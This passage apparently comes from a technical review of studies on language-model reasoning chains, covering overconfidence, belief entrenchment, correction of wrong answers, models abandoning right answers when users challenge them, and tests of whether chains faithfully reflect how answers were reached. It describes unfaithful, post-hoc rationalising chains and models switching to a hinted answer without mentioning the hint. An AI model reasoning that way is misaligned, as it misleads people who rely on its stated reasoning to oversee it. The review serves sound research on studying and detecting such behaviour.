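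In one example, the task is to find the five subsets of {18, 25, 16, 45, 48, 40, 38, 14, 22, 8} that sum to 62. A model that lists only 14 + 48 and 22 + 40 has added both correctly, but its recall, the share of solutions it has found, is 40%. If it gives a confidence of 95%, Guan and colleagues count it as overconfident by 55 percentage points.

On timetabling, every model that wrote short chains had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 78% when its stated confidence was compared with its recall, the share of valid timetables it found. Models trained to write long chains had a lower ECE in all three model families, and the ECE of OpenAI's o4-mini fell below 10%. The open models remained badly overconfident. With long chains, Qwen3-8B found only 10% of the valid timetables and had an ECE of 77%.

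Two of the three comparisons involve different models, DeepSeek-V3 against DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini against o4-mini, so they differ in more than chain length. Qwen3-8B is a cleaner case because the same model can run with its long reasoning on or off. The wording of the confidence question also matters. The researchers scored the reply against completeness, but they asked for confidence in "the proposed answer", which a model could take to mean the correctness of the solutions it had listed.

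Guan and colleagues also found a strong negative correlation between chain length and confidence. This could reflect difficulty, since hard problems tend to produce both longer chains and lower confidence. Welch and colleagues found the same correlation among their vision-language models, even though having a chain raised answer probability. Both findings can hold because a model can be less confident on questions with long chains than on questions with short ones, yet more confident on both than it would be without a chain.

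Guan and colleagues also interrupted long chains at set points and made the model answer with the reasoning it had so far. The more rounds of reflection the model had completed, the more solutions it found and the less confidence it stated. Difficulty cannot explain this result, because the problems stayed the same and only the amount of reasoning changed.

Differences between the tasks may explain why this result differs from Mei and colleagues'. When a model searches for subsets, it can check each sum exactly, and every new solution proves that its earlier list was incomplete. More reasoning therefore produces evidence against an early, confident answer. If the model is instead trying to recall the year of a commission, more reasoning gives it no new facts to test its guess against, only more text consistent with that guess. No study has yet varied whether reasoning can produce such evidence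 while holding the model and the measure of confidence fixed.

The studies also measure confidence in different sets of answers. Mei and colleagues found that confidence rose on questions whose answers stayed wrong. Guan and colleagues found that average confidence fell, but their average includes answers that the extra reasoning had improved, so confidence in those that did not improve might have risen.

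### The Hypothesis Lock-In Model

Guan and colleagues attribute overconfidence to reasoning that settles on a few paths too early, and regard longer chains as a remedy. Hiremath and Hiremath start from a similar idea but argue that longer chains can make the problem worse. Their Hypothesis Lock-In Model works as follows:

1. Given a question, the language model draws an initial hypothesis, *h*₀, which is either right or wrong.
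2. It writes the chain one token at a time. Each token depends on the question, *h*₀ and the tokens before it, so text that supports *h*₀ is more likely than text that contradicts it.
3. As supporting text builds up, the next token becomes at least as likely to support *h*₀ as the last one was. The expected share of supporting tokens therefore never falls.
4. Stated confidence rises with that share.
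5. Whether the final answer is correct depends only on whether *h*₀ was correct.

A longer chain therefore raises confidence, or at least never lowers it, without changing accuracy. If *h*₀ for the film review is "positive", the model is likely to interpret the stock phrase as praise, then the joke as friendly, and finish with more confidence in "positive" than it had at the start. Confidence in wrong hypotheses grows while accuracy on them remains zero, so the gap between mean confidence and accuracy widens.

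The argument is valid, but it depends mostly on step 5, which Hiremath and Hiremath do not derive. They assume that correctness is fixed once the model draws *h*₀, so no chain ever changes a wrong answer into a right one. They therefore assume the conclusion that reasoning fails to correct errors. In a separate argument, they allow for corrections but call them improbable, without estimating how often they happen.

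The assumption also conflicts with the U-shaped curve the model is supposed to explain, in which ECE falls with a little reasoning and rises with more. Hiremath and Hiremath, who call this pattern calibration drift, attribute the initial fall to reasoning that corrects surface errors, but step 5 rules out such corrections. They acknowledge that real models can revise a hypothesis partway through a chain, and describe their propositions as stylised.

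Revision is easy to add. Let *e* be the share of initial hypotheses that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the chain corrects, and *s* the share of right hypotheses that it spoils. Then:

accuracy after the chain = (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*) + *e* × *c*

The lock-in model is the special case in which *c* and *s* are both zero. Otherwise, the gap between confidence and accuracy can shrink even as confidence rises, if accuracy rises faster.

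That is what happened in Hiremath and Hiremath's own experiment. They wrote 47 questions designed to tempt a model into a wrong answer, such as whether every C must be an A if every A is a B and every B is a C. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered each question three times under four instructions, from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. Adding the reported gap to the reported accuracy gives the mean stated confidence:

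| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 4.4% |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 10.4% |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 5.0% |
| Extensive | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 1.5% |

Confidence rose by only about 3 points with reasoning because it was already near its maximum. Accuracy rose by 28 points from no reasoning to extensive reasoning, which halved the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the direct answers represent the initial hypotheses and the questions are comparable, the equation above implies that extensive reasoning corrected at least 52% of the wrong hypotheses. The drop in accuracy from brief to step-by-step reasoning fits lock-in better, but it could be noise, since the sample is small.

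By the formula that Hiremath and Hiremath give, ECE can never be smaller than the overall gap, yet every ECE value in the table is far below it. Either the two columns come from different sets of answers or at least one contains an error. The paper's main empirical claim, that calibration was worst after brief reasoning, relies on the ECE column, whereas calibration measured by the overall gap was worst with no reasoning.

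Hiremath and Hiremath could use only 574 (42%) of the 1,368 responses they collected, because the rest lacked a readable answer or confidence score. They note that models may be more likely to give a vague reply when unsure, in which case the usable responses overstate confidence, and that the usable responses to each instruction may cover a different mix of questions. They tested a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, only without reasoning, so all their evidence about reasoning length comes from one small model.

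A few individual answers do look like lock-in. For example, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly answered "yes" to a question about a syllogism, with a stated confidence of 1.0, both when it answered directly and after brief reasoning. But the model could have made the same logical error both times without the first answer influencing its reasoning.

Hiremath and Hiremath propose a safeguard that compares two measures of confidence. It interrupts a chain of reasoning at intervals, samples several continuations, and stops the chain if the model's stated confidence exceeds the agreement among the continuations by more than a set margin. They have not tested it, and they note a serious gap. If the model settles on the same wrong hypothesis in every sample, agreement is as high as stated confidence and the safeguard does not stop the chain.

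## Whether confident wrong answers survive the reasoning

The lock-in model assumes that a chain of reasoning never corrects a wrong initial hypothesis. Researchers can test this by recording a model's answer before and after the chain, then counting how many wrong answers changed.

### Counting the changes

These invented numbers describe a model that answers 1,000 questions:

| Pre-chain answer | Number | Unchanged | Changed to right | Changed to wrong |
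|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, confident | 100 | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong, unsure | 200 | 110 | 70 | 20 |
| Right, confident | 500 | 490 | – | 10 |
| Right, unsure | 200 | 140 | – | 60 |

After the reasoning, 90 of the 100 confident wrong answers stayed the same, compared with 110 of the 200 unsure ones (55%). Some of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another, which can't happen on a task with two options, such as the film review.

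The chains also spoiled 70 right answers. Accuracy therefore rose only from 70% to 70.8%, even though the chains corrected 78 errors. Many studies report only the accuracy before and after reasoning, which gives a lower limit on the share of errors corrected:

minimum share corrected = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

In this example, the minimum is 2.7% but the true share is 26%. The two are equal only if the chains change no right answers to wrong ones.

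The model was five times as likely to change wrong answers as right ones when it was confident (10% against 2%), but only one and a half times as likely when it was unsure (45% against 30%). Although it changed few confident answers, it was better at picking out the wrong ones among them than among its unsure answers.

### Why fewer reversals need not mean bias

A perfectly rational reasoner would also reverse confident beliefs less often than tentative ones. Suppose a model is 95% confident that a film review is positive, which is odds of 19 to 1. Its chain of reasoning then reaches a joke that is ten times as likely to appear in a negative review as in a positive one. The odds fall to 1.9 to 1, so the model should still answer "positive", with 66% confidence.

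If the model had started at 60% confidence in "positive", or odds of 1.5 to 1, the same joke would have cut that confidence to 13%, and the model should have switched to "negative". The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but the model corrects only the less confident error.

The rational reasoner keeps its wrong answer but becomes much less sure of it. A biased reasoner might play down the joke and end up as confident as before, or more so. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know how confidence changed as well as whether the answer did.

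### Predicting which way a belief will move

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, built a test on this idea. If a rational reasoner could predict that further thought would raise its confidence, it should raise its confidence now. Its expected change in belief must therefore be zero at every starting point. Statisticians call this the martingale property:

expected change in belief, given a prior belief of *p* = 0, for every *p*

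A belief can satisfy this property even if most updates strengthen it. Suppose a belief of 0.8 rises to 0.9 three times out of four and falls to 0.5 the other time. The average afterwards is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, so there is no bias.

To measure departures from the property, He and colleagues fit a straight line to many updates:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × prior belief + error

The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁. A positive slope means beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low. For example, if β₁ is 0.1 and β₀ is −0.05, a belief of 0.9 rises by 0.04 on average and a belief of 0.1 falls by 0.04. He et al. call this pattern belief entrenchment.

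The study tested six models on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. Each model reasoned under three instructions, either in a single chain or in a debate with a copy of itself. A separate model, GPT-4o, read each step and scored how strongly the step expressed the belief, from 0 to 1.

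Of the 54 scores for single chains, 51 were positive. Averaging the reported scores for each kind of question gives:

| Questions | Single chain | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.037 | −0.010 |
| Opinions | 0.102 | 0.072 |
| Paper decisions | 0.057 | 0.143 |

He et al. report a score of 0.086 for single chains on paper decisions, but that figure matches the average only if the minus signs are dropped. All three negative scores came from this task, under an instruction to stick to the initial belief that should have made entrenchment worse. An instruction to think critically hardly helped, with an average score of 0.072, compared with 0.075 for no instruction.

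Each score covers one reasoning step, so a small slope can add up over several steps. If each of five steps moved beliefs away from 0.5 with a slope of 0.1, a belief of 0.6 would rise to about 0.66 without any new evidence.

The result depends on GPT-4o's scores, which correlated well with those of two human raters (0.88 and 0.72). But GPT-4o and the raters all judged the wording, so a chain that opens tentatively and ends with a firm conclusion would produce a positive slope even if the model's underlying confidence never changed. Random errors in scoring the prior belief are less of a concern, because they lower the slope and would tend to hide entrenchment.

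Entrenchment can also be harmless. If the beliefs a model initially holds with 0.7 confidence are right 90% of the time, it should become more confident. He et al. therefore compared the scores with accuracy, and found that combinations of model and instruction with scores further from zero made worse forecasts. But weaker models might simply be both more entrenched and less accurate. Even at a score of zero, the fitted trend for single chains showed forecasting accuracy only slightly better than always answering 50%.

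They did not establish the same link for paper decisions, and suggest that the decisions are too noisy to serve as true labels. The test covers right and wrong beliefs together, so it doesn't show how many confident errors survive.

### Confidence before the chain and the answer after it

Wan and colleagues tested more directly whether answers survive reasoning. They gave three small open models (Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B) multiple-choice questions from five datasets, which covered everyday knowledge, social situations, physical common sense, multi-step factual questions and algebra. They used each model's probabilities for the options before reasoning to determine its pre-chain answer, and the entropy of those probabilities to measure its confidence.

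They then treated reasoning as two stages:

*P*(chain and answer, given the question) = *P*(chain, given the question) × *P*(answer, given the question and chain)

A wrong answer can survive because the model writes a chain that supports it, or because the model writes a chain that supports the right answer and then ignores that chain. To tell which had happened, Wan and colleagues had four larger models read each chain and vote on which option it supported.

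The detailed results are for Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions with five options. The model's confident answers, which included errors, tended to survive the reasoning. Wan and colleagues show this pattern in a plot but give no survival rate.

Most of the failures on these questions came from the first stage. As the model became more confidently wrong, its chains supported the wrong option more often, and its final accuracy fell steadily. It still chose the option its chain supported about as often as before.

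The chains were also shorter on low-entropy questions, where the model was more confident. They contained more about the option they supported and fewer reasons against the others, and they were more likely to state a conclusion outright. This could reflect a biased search for reasons, but it could also be that these questions were easy for the model and needed little reasoning.

A further experiment gave each model a chain written by another model that supported a different answer from its own pre-chain answer. The table shows how often the reader adopted the chain's answer:

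| Questions | Reader of the chain | Strong belief | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | OLMo2-7B | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| Everyday knowledge | Mistral-7B | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| Social situations | OLMo2-7B | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| Social situations | Mistral-7B | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Confident models resisted contrary reasoning more often, though they still followed it in 38–51% of cases. Some of this resistance may have been justified. If confidence predicts accuracy, a chain that contradicts a confident answer is more likely to be wrong than one that contradicts a guess. The experiment scored only whether the model followed the chain, so it did not measure how often resisting was the right choice.

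All of Wan and colleagues' evidence is correlational, because they compared different questions instead of changing a model's confidence in the same answer. A question built on a common misconception could produce both a confident wrong answer and a chain of reasoning that repeats the misconception, without either causing the other. They also scored accuracy against the datasets' recorded labels, so some of the confident errors may be right answers to mislabelled questions.

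The overall accuracies show how much the models differed:

| Model | Everyday knowledge, before and after | Algebra, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 71.1% → 69.0% | 21.7% → 34.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 70.5% → 74.2% | 29.1% → 48.0% |
| OLMo2-7B | 62.3% → 76.6% | 24.4% → 52.8% |

On the everyday questions, reasoning must have corrected at least 38% of OLMo2-7B's wrong answers, while Mistral-7B did slightly worse with reasoning. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's stronger initial beliefs, since its entropy was much lower on almost every dataset. That explanation is plausible, but the three models differ in many other ways.

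They also ranked the datasets by how susceptible they thought each was to confirmation bias, and reported that Mistral's gains from reasoning strictly followed the ranking. The fit is close but not exact, because Mistral lost 0.8 points on physical common sense and gained 0.2 on social situations, even though they had ranked social situations as more susceptible. The other two models' gains did not follow the ranking.

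### When reasoning overturns the first guess

Wan and colleagues looked only at single, fairly short chains. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The First Impression Problem* that models trained to reason at length can revise far more of their first guesses. They made three reasoning models answer each question immediately, 64 times, and took the most common answer as the first guess. Then they let the models reason normally.

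The tasks were counting letters in a word, logic puzzles, and AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a demanding American mathematics competition. The last column is the minimum share of wrong guesses that reasoning must have corrected:

| Task | Model | First guess right | Right after reasoning | Wrong guesses corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting | DeepSeek-R1 | 55.8% | 99.2% | At least 98% |
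| Letter counting | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 17.3% | 73.3% | At least 68% |
| Logic puzzles | DeepSeek-R1 | 29.4% | 54.0% | At least 35% |
| Logic puzzles | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 24.9% | 27.2% | At least 3% |
| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3% | 76.7% | At least 76% |
| AIME 2024 | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0% | 63.3% | At least 63% |

These figures show that reasoning does not always defend the first answer. They are weaker evidence about confident answers, because a model asked for an instant answer to a competition problem may be guessing almost at random, in which case there is no confident answer to revise.

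An overturned guess can still affect the chain of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 tended to guess 2 when asked how many times "r" appears in "strawberry". It then counted 3 in its reasoning, but went back to check several times. Dang and colleagues split the questions into halves by how far the first guesses were from the final answer. Chains were 21–43% longer in the half where the guesses were further away.

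This measure counts a conflict only when the final answer differs from the guess, so a wrong guess that survives the chain does not count as one. The comparison therefore shows what happens when the reasoning departs from a guess, but leaves out the chains that may have rationalised one.

Another of their experiments changes a model's belief while keeping the question the same. They took 500 letter-counting questions on which R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's guesses were close to its reasoned answers, and fine-tuned the model on statements giving a wrong count for the word in each question. For comparison, they trained it on wrong counts for other words.

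The planted counts made the model's chains 28% longer and lowered its accuracy after reasoning to 83.4%, compared with 89.5% after the comparison training. But the model answered only 16.6% of the questions incorrectly, so at least 83.4% of the planted errors did not survive the reasoning.

Training on correct counts for words where the first guesses had been far off had the opposite effect. Accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 67.0% after training on correct counts for other words, and the chains of reasoning were 31% shorter.

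This is causal evidence that a wrong belief can interfere with reasoning, but that reasoning usually overcomes it on this task. Letter counting is a favourable case because the model can check its work exactly, as it can in the subset task. The accuracy figures do not measure how confident the model was in the counts planted by training.

### What happens after the first written answer

Long chains of reasoning often reach an answer and then keep going, with phrases such as "Wait, let me double-check". In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined this later reasoning in eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They collected 3,427 chains from each model and used another language model to find every line that gave a candidate answer. They call the text between one candidate and the next a reflection.

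Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning the next candidate answer was the same as the last or both were correct. Corrective reflections, which turned a wrong candidate into a right one, usually made up less than 2%. Most reflections follow answers that were already right, so these figures are not strong evidence that models defend their errors.

Suppose a model writes 100 chains, each with a first answer and five reflections, and 80 of the first answers are right. If the model corrects 4 of the 20 wrong answers, each in a single reflection, it has repaired 20% of its errors, but corrective reflections make up 0.8% of the total (4 of 500).

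The accuracy of the first and final answers gives a better idea of the repair rate. Averaged over the five sets of problems, first answers were right 61.5–89.1% of the time, depending on the model, and later reasoning added 1.4–3.5 points. By the formula above, the models repaired at least 7–19% of their wrong first answers. The figures for one of them, Qwen3-8B, vary widely with the problems:

| Problems | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers repaired |
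|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | At least 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | At least 9% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | At least 14% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | At least 28% |
| Math500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | At least 67% |

Math500 is the easiest set, so the high repair rate there could mean that the model corrects slips more readily than deep misunderstandings. But it could also come from extraction errors. Human checkers judged about 6% of sampled candidates to be badly extracted. Only 7.8% of Qwen3-8B's first answers on Math500 were wrong, so misread candidates could account for many of the apparent repairs.

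These first answers also come partway through the reasoning, not before it. On average, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote about 7,200 tokens before its first candidate answer. By then it may already have dropped its initial guess, as in Dang and colleagues' experiments, or abandoned several approaches without stating an answer. *First Try Matters* therefore measures how firmly models keep conclusions they reached by reasoning, but not how confident they were in those conclusions.

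Kang and colleagues also tried to train models to correct themselves. They fine-tuned two small models on correct solutions and varied the share of training chains that contained a corrected mistake, from none to all. After a wrong candidate answer, the chance that the next one was right stayed at 4–6% regardless of that share.

Reinforcement learning had a similar result in the two models compared before and after it, with most of the benefit coming from fewer errors in the first answer. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in one model and 4.6 points in the other, while the gain from later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

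When a model confirms its earlier reasoning, the confirmation may often be habitual and have little effect on the answer. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, studied reflections that only affirm earlier content, usually after correct steps. When they restarted chains at these points, the models sometimes reflected again and sometimes continued the solution. The first word of these reflections, such as "Wait", tended to have a lower probability than the first word of other reflections.

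Liu and colleagues used this difference to suppress such reflections by blocking "wait" whenever the model gave it a low probability. Across five models, this shortened the output by 8.4–18.7% and left accuracy nearly unchanged. If the blocked passages had been keeping the answers from changing, removing them should have changed more results. The average could still hide an effect on wrong answers, because most of the approved steps were correct.

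Kang and colleagues cut off all reflection by stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer. The model used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Some of the reflection was therefore correcting errors, even though most of it only repeated the answer.

### Recovery from planted errors

The best evidence for revision comes from experiments that insert errors into a chain. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this with nine open reasoning models. They selected 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had solved, and cut each correct chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through.

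At each point, the researchers changed the chain in one of seven ways, such as adding a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, or replacing a step with an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. The model then continued from there eight times, and they counted it as robust if at least five answers were right.

Robustness was close to perfect in most cases. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the least robust, and early changes reduced robustness more than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after up to five wrong steps, with their own reasoning between those steps.

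In ordinary chains, about 15% of the models' sentences questioned the preceding reasoning. This share rose sharply straight after an inserted error and returned to normal within about five sentences. In one example, a model read a false rule about multiplying by 9, wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and went back to the problem.

Rewording a chain without changing its meaning instead removed many expressions of doubt, and the share of sentences expressing doubt stayed at about 8% after the model took over again. Rewording also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. The model seems to recover less often when it expresses less doubt, although rewording may also alter other features of a chain that help the model reason.

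Forcing a model to doubt by adding "Wait" after a wrong step helped much less, raising robustness on the logic problems by less than one percentage point on average. Adding it after the start of an unrelated chain of reasoning helped far more, by 20.5 points when the unrelated chain came early. "Wait" may be better at bringing a model back to the question than at helping it find a mistake.

Recovery from planted errors is weak evidence that a model can correct its own. The model could already solve every problem, and the chain was correct up to the inserted error, so the model's knowledge and the earlier steps both supported the right answer. When a model makes its own mistake, its knowledge may have caused the mistake, and its earlier steps may support it.

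In the film review example, a model that understands the joke can recover from a researcher's inserted claim that "the joke is friendly" by returning to its original reading, but a model that misread the joke has no correct reading to return to. The first model's recovery could be a form of persistence, because it keeps its initial answer despite an argument against it. Wan and colleagues' models did much the same when they resisted another model's chain.

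An inserted step may also look out of place, because a different model, with no special training in reasoning, wrote the wrong steps and false facts. In one case the researchers inserted a correct step from that model, and the reasoning model still wrote "Wait" before accepting it. This suggests that the reasoning model questions inserted steps partly because the text is unfamiliar, which would not be true of its own mistakes.

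The experiment does show that models can reject a wrong step in the middle of a chain and keep going. They need this ability to revise their own errors, but they also have to notice those errors. Kang and colleagues' repair rates for models' own errors suggest that noticing is the harder part.

### Change of mind under challenge

A challenge from a user can also make a model reconsider. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave 700 factual multiple-choice questions to nine reasoning models, most of them since superseded. When a model answered correctly, they followed up with eight challenges in random order, ranging from "Are you sure?" to claims that most people disagreed or that a specific wrong answer was right.

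Models varied greatly in how often they gave up right answers when challenged. GPT-OSS-120B gave up about 5% of its right answers at least once, GPT-5.1 about 6%, DeepSeek-R1 40%, and Claude 4.5 52%, although Claude had the highest accuracy before any challenge. Many of the changes were temporary. Most often, a model gave a wrong answer for at least two rounds before returning to the right one.

Suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge for every model. Claiming to be an expert was the least effective overall. Neither kind of message contained evidence, so a rational reasoner should have learned little from either except that someone disagreed.

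Confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its correlation with correctness was 0.07, and its AUROC was 0.57, only slightly better than guessing. Li and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence produced by long reasoning.

The models gave up right answers when challenged, so persistence within a chain does not carry over to every situation. A model may repeat its conclusion through several rounds of its own checking, then drop it when a user objects. But dropping an answer does not show that the model found an error. If a challenge changed 40% of a model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, it would correct many errors without the model having recognised any of them.

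Li and colleagues challenged only right answers, so they could not make this comparison. Several models had higher average accuracy under challenge than at the start, but the first figure covers only questions that the model had already answered correctly, while the second covers all 700. The difference is therefore not evidence that the models recovered from errors, although the paper suggests it is. To find out whether a challenge helps a model recognise confident mistakes, researchers would have to challenge its right and wrong answers equally and compare how often each kind changes at the same level of confidence.

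## Whether a defended wrong answer is a rationalisation or an honest mistake

Repair rates show how many errors remain after the reasoning, but not whether those errors are honest mistakes or rationalisations. Correcting the mistaken step by hand, as in the film review example, would tell the two apart, but someone would have to find and correct that step in every chain.

Researchers therefore use indirect tests of faithfulness. No gold standard exists to check these tests against, as *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) acknowledges, so each one relies on an assumption that can fail:

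| Test | Result that suggests rationalisation | What the test assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the chain short | The model already gives its final answer | The early answer did not come from reasons that the chain states later |
| Remove steps | The answer's probability barely changes | The model cannot fill in the missing steps |
| Corrupt steps | The answer stays the same | The model has no other source for the answer, such as a line that states it |
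| Plant a hint | The model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint | The hint caused the switch, and not by way of the stated reasoning |
| Ask human annotators | The text shows signs of working back from an answer | Rationalisation leaves visible signs |
| Ask another model to judge | The judge rates the chain unfaithful | The judge responds to the reasoning and not just to a wrong answer |
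| Probe hidden states | A classifier separates the two kinds of chain | The training labels are right, and the signal reflects what caused the answer |

### Removing steps

The step-removal test deletes one step at a time and measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes. For a chain of *T* steps:

step-removal score = (1/*T*) × sum over steps of |*P*(answer given the full chain) − *P*(answer given the chain without that step)|

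Suppose a three-step chain about the film review gives "positive" a probability of 0.98. The probability is 0.90 without the first step, 0.68 without the second, and still 0.98 without the third. The score is the average change, which is 0.13 for changes of 0.08, 0.30 and 0. Researchers read a higher score as a sign of faithfulness, because the answer depends on more of the stated steps.

However, a low score could mean either that the model ignored its steps or that it understands the problem well enough to do without one of them. It could also come from an honest misreading. If the model misreads the joke every time it sees the review, deleting the sentence about the joke won't change its answer.

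### Corrupting steps and the stated answer

Researchers can instead put errors into some steps without removing any. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that researchers using this test can mistake the place where the answer appears in a chain for the place where the reasoning happens.

Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, read worked solutions to school word problems from the GSM8K dataset and answer each problem. The solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Errors in the last third of a solution cut the model's accuracy from 97% to 21%, while errors in the first or middle third did not lower it. When Garcia removed just the sentence stating the answer, errors in the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, which suggests that the model had relied mostly on that sentence rather than on the last steps of the reasoning.

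A further experiment combined right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong answer lines:

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B correct | Qwen3-8B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 99% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

The answer line affected the model's answer far more than the steps did. If an answer stays the same when the reasoning steps are corrupted, the model may have copied it from the answer line rather than settled on it before the chain began.

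The effect depends on the model and on where the wrong answer appears. When the reasoning was correct but the last line was wrong, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer every time in one version of the test, compared with 30% of the time for Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B. In another version, Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the chain, but 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a header above the question. Garcia did not test the largest commercial models.

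Models also copied wrong answers inserted into their own chains. When Garcia changed the last line of Qwen 2.5-3B's chains, the model followed the false answer 69% of the time. A wrong answer stated partway through a chain might influence the final answer in the same way, but Garcia's experiments do not show whether it does.

Garcia recommends that researchers who corrupt chains of reasoning confirm that the model cannot answer from the question alone, record where the answer appears in the chain, and test errors at every position.

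### Cutting the chain short

Garcia also interrupted Qwen 2.5-3B as it wrote its own solutions. The model answered correctly 1.5% of the time before any steps, 14% after two steps, 27% after three, and 56% after the whole chain. Only 3.5% of the answers that ended up right were already right after the first step. The model needed its steps to solve these problems, so the chains were not explanations of answers it already had.

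That figure covers only final answers that were right. A study of defended errors would need to measure how many wrong final answers the model had already given before or just after it started to reason. Even a high figure would not prove rationalisation, because, as Lanham and colleagues caution, a chain may state the reasons that led the model to an early answer.

### What human annotators can see

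The chains in *FaithCoT-Bench* come from four models, all since superseded, and cover logic, factual questions, algebra and biology. Two experts labelled each chain independently, discussed cases where they disagreed or were unsure, then checked each other's labels and discarded any case they could not settle. Their final agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.81 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Because this was measured after the discussions and discards, it makes the task look easier than it was.

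The label "unfaithful" covers more than rationalisation. The annotators classed 42% of unfaithful chains as post-hoc reasoning, in which the steps justify an answer fixed in advance. The other 58% were spurious chains, whose steps sound coherent but do not really connect to the question or the answer. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step, which could just as easily come from careless writing.

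The annotators judged each chain from its text alone. The benchmark is based on the assumption that unfaithful reasoning leaves recognisable clues, so a rationalisation without a visible flaw would probably be labelled faithful. The labels therefore record which chains look unfaithful to experts. The annotators could not test by reading whether different reasoning would have changed the answer.

### How many wrong answers are honest errors

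Angdembay and colleagues analysed 1,303 chains from a later release of this collection:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

Of the 340 unfaithful chains, 233 (69%) ended in wrong answers. But the annotators marked 281 of the 514 chains with wrong answers (55%) as faithful, so by these labels most of the errors were honest. Unfaithful reasoning was still much more common among wrong answers than among right ones, at 45% compared with 14%.

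Whether honest errors are a narrow majority depends on the labels used. By the counts in the benchmark's own paper, 189 of 393 wrong-answer chains (48%) are faithful. The later release also has a separate yes-or-no label for unfaithfulness, which disagrees with the main labels on some chains. By that label, 253 of the 514 wrong-answer chains (49%) are faithful. The safer conclusion is that about half of the errors looked honest.

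Rationalisations probably account for only part of the other half, since many unfaithful chains were disconnected instead. If post-hoc reasoning made up 42% of the unfaithful chains with wrong answers, as it did of unfaithful chains overall, about a fifth of all wrong answers would be rationalisations. This is a rough estimate, because the proportion may differ between wrong and right answers.

Angdembay and colleagues also suspect that the annotators knew whether each answer was right. If so, the annotators may have looked harder for flaws in chains that led to wrong answers, which would inflate the share they marked unfaithful.

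### Why automatic measures fail on wrong answers

Angdembay and colleagues tested whether automatic measures could reproduce the annotators' labels. The table gives the AUROC of four measures for detecting unfaithful chains. The first three rows cover the 633 chains with complete data, and the last covers all 1,303.

| Measure | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-removal score, used as intended | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
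| Number of steps without logical support | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Number of steps | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Language model as judge | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Across the 633 chains, whether an answer was wrong predicted unfaithfulness with an AUROC of 0.70, higher than any automatic measure except the judge. A measure can therefore seem to detect unfaithfulness when it mostly detects errors. Among the 270 wrong answers, where detecting errors cannot help, only the judge was detectably better than chance. With a sample this small, some of the other measures could still have a modest effect.

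The count of unsupported steps worked on right answers mainly because longer chains contain more unsupported steps. When the researchers used the share of unsupported steps instead, the result fell to chance on right answers too.

Among right answers, the step-removal score averaged 0.23 for faithful chains and 0.41 for unfaithful ones, so it wrongly rated the unfaithful chains as more faithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model which has solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing, whereas deleting part of a rationalisation does more damage if the model needed it to reach the answer. If so, the score measures how much the answer depends on the text, whether or not the text describes how the model first arrived at it.

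The averages for wrong answers were much closer, at 0.37 for faithful chains and 0.40 for unfaithful ones. The score is therefore almost no help in telling an honest error from an unfaithful one.

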